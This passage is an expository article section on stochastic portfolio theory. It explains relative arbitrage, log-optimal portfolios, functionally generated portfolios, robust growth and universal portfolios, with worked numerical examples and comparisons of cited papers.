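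Itkin (2026), in *Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact*, instead assumes that the investor's purchases raise prices, their sales lower them, and these effects fade over time. Buying a share then raises the market value of the shares the investor already owns, which overstates their wealth. To avoid this, Itkin compares strategies only after the investor has traded back into the market portfolio. Relative arbitrage is still possible under conditions similar to the original ones, but the investor has to trade more slowly and accept a smaller lead over the market. In tests on historical US data, price impact reduced performance, and the accumulated profit from volatility tended to grow more slowly.

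Itkin's master formula applies to the version of the method in which relative wealth is a sum. A formula for Fernholz's original version is harder to derive because the size of the trades grows with the investor's wealth.

### Short selling

The portfolios in the table of generating functions never sell short. In *The Geometry of Admissible Short Selling in Discrete-Time Stochastic Portfolio Theory*, Xu and Cui (2026) asked when an investor can sell short without risking bankruptcy relative to the market. Suppose two stocks are of equal size, and the investor puts 150% of their wealth into the first and −50% into the second. The formula for relative wealth gives 3μ₁′ − μ₂′, which reaches zero if the first stock's weight falls to a quarter, so the position is safe only if that cannot happen in one period.

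Xu and Cui prove that if the market weights can take any values, any portfolio with short sales can go bankrupt. If the weights always stay within a smaller region, away from the edges, some portfolios with short sales cannot go bankrupt. The investor can then use a generating function that is concave on that region but would become negative outside it.

With the entropy strategy, an investor who starts in a market of 500 equal companies can replace H(μ) with H(μ) − 4.94 if entropy cannot fall below 4.94. The investor then holds 4.94 fewer units of every company, which can require selling the largest ones short. It still takes 32 years for a lead over the market to become certain, but the lead at any time is almost five times as large, as is any shortfall before then. The investor can lose everything if the market becomes more concentrated than they thought possible.

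### Price-based weights

Some indices, including the Dow Jones Industrial Average and Japan's Nikkei 225, weight companies by share price instead of total value. *A Price-Based Framework for Stochastic Portfolio Theory* (An and Kim, 2026) adapts the theory to such benchmarks. The main complication is stock splits. If two companies' shares cost $100 and $50, their price weights are two-thirds and one-third. If the first company then replaces each share with two, both prices become $50 and the weights become equal, although nobody has gained or lost anything.

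In this example, the split raises the entropy of the price weights from 0.918 bits to 1 bit without adding to the investor's wealth, so An and Kim subtract all such jumps in their master formula. This removes the guarantee, because entropy can fall between splits at the investor's expense, and each split can then restore it without making up the loss. The investor's total losses from falling entropy therefore no longer have a limit. An and Kim give an example with two stocks in which repeated splits keep resetting the weights to one-half each, and the relative wealth of the entropy strategy falls without limit, even below zero.

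An and Kim show that any benefit from knowing about a split in advance has to come from ordinary price movements before the split, because the split itself does not change the value of any holding.

An and Kim also compared the two kinds of weights on New York Stock Exchange data from 2002 to 2021. Diversity-weighted portfolios based on prices gained less relative to their own benchmark than those based on company value did, although both accumulated similar profits from volatility. But the price-weighted benchmarks did better than the value-weighted ones, so the price-based portfolios finished ahead when all the portfolios were measured against the same value-weighted benchmark.

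## How growth optimality and relative arbitrage differ

The table compares log-optimal investing with relative arbitrage on four points.

| | Log-optimal portfolio | Relative arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Every strategy with the same assets and information | The market portfolio |
| Promise | With probability one, no rival has a higher long-run growth rate | Certainty of not trailing at a fixed date, and a chance of being ahead |
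| Knowledge needed | The distribution of returns | Current market weights, and an assumption about how they move |
| Relative entropy | Between probability distributions | Between lists of weights |

The log-optimal portfolio grows at least as fast in the long run as any other strategy, including holding the market. A relative arbitrage has to outperform only the market, and other strategies may outperform it by a wide margin.

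If a portfolio has a higher growth rate than the market, almost every possible history contains a date after which the portfolio stays ahead. But the date varies from one history to another, and it may have no upper limit. Relative arbitrage requires a single date that works for all of these histories.

A log-optimal investor who is wrong about the distribution of returns loses some growth. An investor seeking relative arbitrage can ignore expected returns, but has to assume something like a minimum rate of variation in the market weights. If that assumption fails, the portfolio is no longer certain to outperform the market.

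In the theory of log-optimal portfolios, D(P‖Q) compares the true distribution of returns, P, with a distribution Q that represents an investor's beliefs or fair prices. Nobody can observe this divergence because P is unknown. In stochastic portfolio theory, D(b‖μ) compares the portfolio fractions b with the market weights μ, both of which an investor can look up.

### Faster growth without a certain lead

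Suppose a market consists of two companies that start at equal size and whose shares move independently. Each share has a constant expected return of 2% a year above cash and a constant volatility of 20%. By the continuous-time formula, each share has the same long-run growth rate as cash. So does the market, because its total value is always between one and two times that of the larger company. The log-optimal portfolio keeps half its money in each share and outgrows the market by 1% a year.

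This portfolio can still trail the market at any date, because it keeps selling shares of the company that is outperforming. Its chance of trailing is 31% after 10 years, 24% after 100 and 1.7% after 1,000.

No other strategy is certain to beat this market either. Fernholz and Karatzas (2010), in *On optimal arbitrage*, give a test that applies when there are as many independent random shocks as shares and no share duplicates a combination of the others. (This is Daniel Fernholz, not Robert.) Start the market and the log-optimal portfolio with one unit each, and take the expected value at date T of

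market wealth / log-optimal wealth.

If this is 1, no relative arbitrage exists. If it is below 1, one does.

The first half of the test follows from the numéraire property, which limits every strategy's expected ratio to at most 1. A relative arbitrage is never behind the market at date T and is sometimes ahead, so its expected ratio must be higher than the market's. No relative arbitrage can therefore exist if the market's expected ratio is 1. With constant expected returns and volatilities, each share's expected ratio is exactly 1 at every date, and so is the market's.

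Fernholz and Karatzas also mention the case where each share's expected return equals its covariance with the market. The market is then the log-optimal portfolio, so nobody can be certain of beating it.

### A certain lead without faster growth

A relative arbitrage can beat the market by very little. If an investor puts 1% of their money into a strategy that is certain to beat the market and leaves the rest in the market, the combination is also certain to beat the market, but only by a hundredth as much.

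Even a lead that keeps growing need not raise the growth rate. In the constant-volatility market, the weights hardly move once one company dominates. In a constant-movement market, by contrast, the first company's weight moves with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year, whatever its size, and neither company ever fails. This is unrealistic when one company is very small, since a company that made up 1% of the market would need a relative volatility of about 1,000%.

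An investor in this market can use the entropy strategy, whose relative wealth is [H(μ now) + A]/H(μ at the start). The accumulated variation A grows by at least 0.02 a year, and two equal companies have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, so the investor is certain to be ahead of the market after 35 years. But A and relative wealth both grow roughly linearly, as long as the market does not spend more and more of its time with one company making up almost all of it. The logarithm of relative wealth, divided by time, then shrinks to zero, so the investor gets further and further ahead of the market but has the same long-run growth rate.

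A log-optimal investor can outgrow this market by at least 4.9% a year. If the two companies are equal in size again after 100 years, a portfolio that achieves this rate has 139 times the market's wealth, while the entropy strategy typically has about 4.5 times.

### Why both can exist in one market

Standard models exclude relative arbitrage by assuming a fair distribution under which the same events are possible as under the true one. Karatzas and Kardaras (2008), in *The numéraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models*, proved that a much weaker condition is enough for log-optimal investing, even though an investor with access to a sure profit might seem able to borrow to enlarge it without limit.

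An unbounded profit with bounded risk is a sequence of strategies that start with one unit of money and never go into debt, such that for any level of wealth, however high, some strategy in the sequence has at least a fixed positive chance of exceeding it. The numéraire portfolio exists, with finite wealth at the end, exactly when the market offers no such sequence. One direction is easy to prove, because no strategy has more than a 1/m chance of reaching m times the numéraire portfolio's wealth. If that wealth is finite, no sequence of strategies can keep a fixed chance of reaching ever higher levels.

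Arbitrage, which Karatzas and Kardaras describe as "the certainty of making something more out of something", can exist in a market without unbounded profits. When portfolios are unrestricted, a fair distribution of the standard kind exists only if the market has neither. A relative arbitrage therefore rules out the fair distribution, but the log-optimal portfolio may still exist.

Their example has one stock and uses cash that earns no interest as the benchmark. The stock starts at $1, and its price S moves like the distance from a fixed point to a particle that wanders at random in three dimensions. The price never reaches zero, because its expected rise per unit of time is 1/S dollars, which is very large when S is small.

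An investor can be certain of beating cash by trading the stock to reproduce a ticket that pays $1 if the stock's price is above zero after one unit of time. The cost of doing this depends on the size of the price's random shocks but not on its expected return, so we can calculate it using a hypothetical price that has the same shocks but no upward drift, and can fall below zero. Under that price, the ticket is worth Φ(1), or 84 cents. The stock's price is always above zero, so the ticket always pays $1, and the investor is certain to gain 18.9%.

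Borrowing can increase this gain only to a limit, because the ticket's value can fall by up to 41% before it pays out. An investor whose debts must never exceed their assets can therefore hold at most 2.46 times their wealth in tickets, which raises the certain gain to 46.5%.

The log-optimal investor holds the stock. Its expected log return is 0.516, compared with 0.382 for the largest certain gain. But the stock returns less than that gain about a third of the time and loses money 13% of the time.

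The lack of a fair distribution explains the size of the gain. Dividing the true probabilities by log-optimal wealth gives a total mass of 0.683 instead of 1. The missing 0.317 is the probability that a price with no upward drift would reach zero during the investment period, which the real price never does. The largest payoff that can be guaranteed is 1/0.683, or $1.465 per dollar invested.

Karatzas and Kardaras also show that expected returns and volatilities alone do not determine whether arbitrage exists. They construct a second stock whose expected return and volatility match the first stock's at every moment, but which moves in response to a separate source of randomness. Unlike the first, the second stock offers no arbitrage. Expected returns and volatilities do, however, determine whether the log-optimal portfolio exists. In a market without jumps or restrictions on portfolios, it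 exists if the squared market price of risk, added up over time, stays finite.

### The largest certain lead

Fernholz and Karatzas asked how far ahead of the market an investor can be certain to finish. They defined u(T) as the smallest fraction of the market's starting value that an investor needs to be certain of matching the market at date T. An investor who starts with the whole value can then be certain of finishing with 1/u(T) times the market's wealth. Fernholz and Karatzas proved that u(T) equals the expected value of the ratio in their test, which is market wealth divided by log-optimal wealth.

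Unlike log-optimal wealth, u(T) does not depend on expected returns, provided they keep the companies in the real market from failing. When covariances depend only on the companies' current values, u(T) is the probability that no company's value reaches zero before date T in an imaginary market with the same covariances but no tendency for the weights to rise or fall.

In the constant-movement market, the first company's weight would then follow a Brownian motion that starts at 50%. That weight would have a 22.8% chance of reaching 0% or 100% within ten years, so u(10) is 0.772. As in the stock example, the investor in effect buys a ticket that pays unless a company fails, and no company fails in the real market.

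| Years | Smallest starting fraction, u(T) | Certain wealth relative to the market | Certain growth advantage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.949 | 1.05 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.772 | 1.29 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.474 | 2.11 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 0.108 | 9.26 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 109 | 4.7% |

The entropy strategy first becomes certain to be ahead of the market after 35 years. By then, the best strategy is certain to have more than four times the market's wealth. But the best strategy requires exact knowledge of the covariances, whereas the entropy strategy requires only a lower limit on the rate of variation.

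*Topics in Stochastic Portfolio Theory* notes that explicit solutions exist only for "fairly trivial toy examples", and the constant-movement market is one of these. *Optimal arbitrage under model uncertainty* (2012) considers an investor who does not know the covariances exactly either. The investor needs enough starting capital to match the market under every model they consider possible. If the amount needed is less than the market's value, they have a strong relative arbitrage that works under all of those models.

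### Growth when expected returns are unknown

Covariances are much easier to estimate than expected returns. Kardaras and Robertson (2010), in *Robust maximization of asymptotic growth*, calculate that for an asset with a volatility of 20%, it takes about 1,600 years of data to estimate the expected return to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. They therefore look for the portfolio with the highest worst-case growth rate across all markets with the same covariances in which no company fails. They exclude only markets whose weights approach the edges so fast that the portfolio keeps losing growth.

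Their solution has the same form as the master formula. For two companies, let x be the first company's weight and c(x) the variance of its movements per year. They look for a positive function G and the largest number λ such that

½ c(x) G″(x) = −λG(x).

This condition makes the profit from volatility accumulate at the same rate λ whatever the weights are. Relative wealth is then

e^(λt) × G(x now)/G(x at the start).

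In the constant-movement market, c is 0.01 and G is sin(πx), which gives a λ of ½ × 0.01 × π², or 4.9% a year. A larger λ would shorten the sine's wavelength, so G would become negative somewhere between 0 and 1. The portfolio holds much more of the smaller company than the market does. When that company makes up 25% of the market, it makes up 84% of the portfolio.

The log-optimal investor can do better by also using expected returns. The constant-movement market must have a force that pushes the weights away from the edges. In the worst case, the log-optimal portfolio is the one generated by sin(πx). If the push is twice as strong as in the worst case, the log-optimal portfolio outgrows the market by 6.6% a year, while the robust portfolio still outgrows it by 4.9%. An investor who doesn't know the strength of the push gives up about 1.6 percentage points of annual growth in this case.

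Robust growth does not require relative arbitrage. In the constant-volatility market, Kardaras and Robertson's equation gives a λ of 1% a year and a portfolio with half its money in each share. The two markets differ near the edges. When one company makes up almost all of the constant-volatility market, the weights move so little that they would never reach the edge, even without any push. The fair distribution therefore has no missing probability, and no strategy is guaranteed to beat the market.

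Where relative arbitrage does exist, Kardaras and Robertson showed that the best strategy for a distant date is almost the same as the robust growth portfolio. Their proof assumes that the market is stable enough in the worst case, though they expect the result to hold more widely. In the constant-movement market, an investor with ten years left holds 82% in a company that makes up 25% of the market, close to the robust portfolio's 84%. With one year left, the investor holds only 32%, because a weight without any push is unlikely to reach the edge in that time.

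The largest certain lead is also a relative entropy between two probability distributions: the fair distribution, and the fair distribution conditioned on no company failing before date T. The strategy with the largest certain lead is log-optimal for an investor who believes the conditioned distribution. Its log return over ten years, 0.258, is the relative entropy from the conditioned distribution to the fair one. Any other distribution that rules out the same failures is further from the fair one, so a log-optimal investor has a higher expected log return under it.

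### Maximising excess growth

In continuous time, maximising the excess growth rate is another goal that does not depend on expected returns. Campbell and Wong compare it with maximising growth. The log-optimal investor maximises the sum of expected excess growth and the weighted average of the assets' expected log returns, while an investor who maximises excess growth ignores the weighted average.

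Maximizing expected log growth and maximizing expected excess growth give the same portfolio when all the assets have the same expected log return. For example, with cash and a stock that doubles or halves with equal probability, both goals put 50% in the stock. If the chance of doubling rises to 60%, the log-optimal share in the stock rises to 80%, but the share that maximizes expected excess growth falls slightly, to 49%. The portfolio with 49% in the stock grows at 0.183 bits per period, compared with 0.214 for the log-optimal one.

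To maximise excess growth, the investor has to equalise E[Xᵢ/R] − E[ln Xᵢ] across the assets they hold, instead of E[Xᵢ/R] alone. An asset with a high expected log return therefore needs a higher expected return relative to the portfolio to be included.

### Learning the portfolio from past weights

A universal portfolio can sometimes reach the log-optimal growth rate without knowing covariances or expected returns. Cover's original version competes only with constant rebalanced portfolios. Cuchiero, Schachermayer and Wong (2018), in *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numéraire portfolio*, let the fractions depend on the current market weights. They compared the long-run growth rates, relative to the market, of three portfolios without short sales:

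- the best such rule in hindsight
- a universal portfolio that spreads its starting money over all the rules
- the log-optimal portfolio

They proved that the three growth rates are equal with probability one under two main assumptions. The first is that the next market weights depend only on the current ones, through probabilities that stay the same over time and make long-run averages converge. The second is that the log-optimal growth rate is finite.

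Market weights are rarely exactly the same on two days, so an unrestricted rule chosen in hindsight could select each day's best share. Cuchiero and colleagues therefore limit how sharply the fractions can change with the weights, then gradually relax the limit.

Comparing the universal portfolio with the best rule requires no probabilities. As in Blum and Kalai's proof, a fraction δ of the starting money goes into rules that grow almost as fast as the best one. Having only δ of the money in these rules lowers the universal portfolio's average log growth over T periods by at most ln(1/δ)/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

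Cuchiero and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show how long this takes. With many companies, there are so many rules that δ can be extremely small. If δ were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the bound would take 10,000 years to fall to 2.3% a year.

The continuous-time analysis uses functionally generated portfolios and assumes that the log-optimal portfolio is one of them. This assumption holds if the expected movements of the market weights, adjusted for covariances, point in the direction in which some function log G rises fastest. With two companies, such a function exists whenever the expected movements depend smoothly on the weights alone. With three or more, there may be no such function if the weights tend to circulate.

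According to Cuchiero and colleagues, Wong had earlier developed a discrete-time version of Cover's method for functionally generated portfolios and described how wealth becomes concentrated in the best of them. In a talk on joint work with Andrew Allan, Christa Cuchiero and Chong Liu, Proemel (2021) described a method that covers a wider range of portfolios and needs no probability model. After suitable scaling, the universal portfolio again grows at the same rate as the best portfolio in hindsight.

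### The worst possible path

More recent work on robust growth brings the two aims closer together. Xu and Cui (2026) report in *Worst-Case Relative Growth of Functionally Generated Portfolios under Restricted Market-Weight Dynamics* that Kardaras and Robertson later also fixed how much time the market spends in each state in the long run. In a related setting, Itkin and Larsson ruled out short selling and optimised over functionally generated portfolios with concave generating functions. In both cases, the investor chooses a portfolio to suit a set of probability models.

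Xu and Cui instead start with a given functionally generated portfolio and a set of paths the market weights are allowed to take, and use no probabilities. They assume that the weights stay within a region away from the edges. The term in the master formula that compares the first and last weights is then bounded, so only the profit from volatility affects the long-run growth rate. They proved that the worst-case growth rate is the lowest average profit over all the patterns of movement that the market can sustain forever.

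For example, suppose a market has two companies, each with a weight between 20% and 80%, and the weights must change by at least 10 percentage points every period. A portfolio that rebalances to half in each company has its lowest long-run growth rate, 0.0289 bits (2.0%) per period, when each weight alternates between 45% and 55%. If the weights could stay constant, the lowest rate would be zero.

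A positive worst-case rate also gives a relative arbitrage, because it applies to every allowed path and the loss from changes in the weights is limited. If the two companies start at equal size, the loss is largest, at 0.322 bits, when one of them falls to 20% of the market. The profit from volatility must exceed this within 12 periods, so the investor is certain to be ahead of the market from then on.
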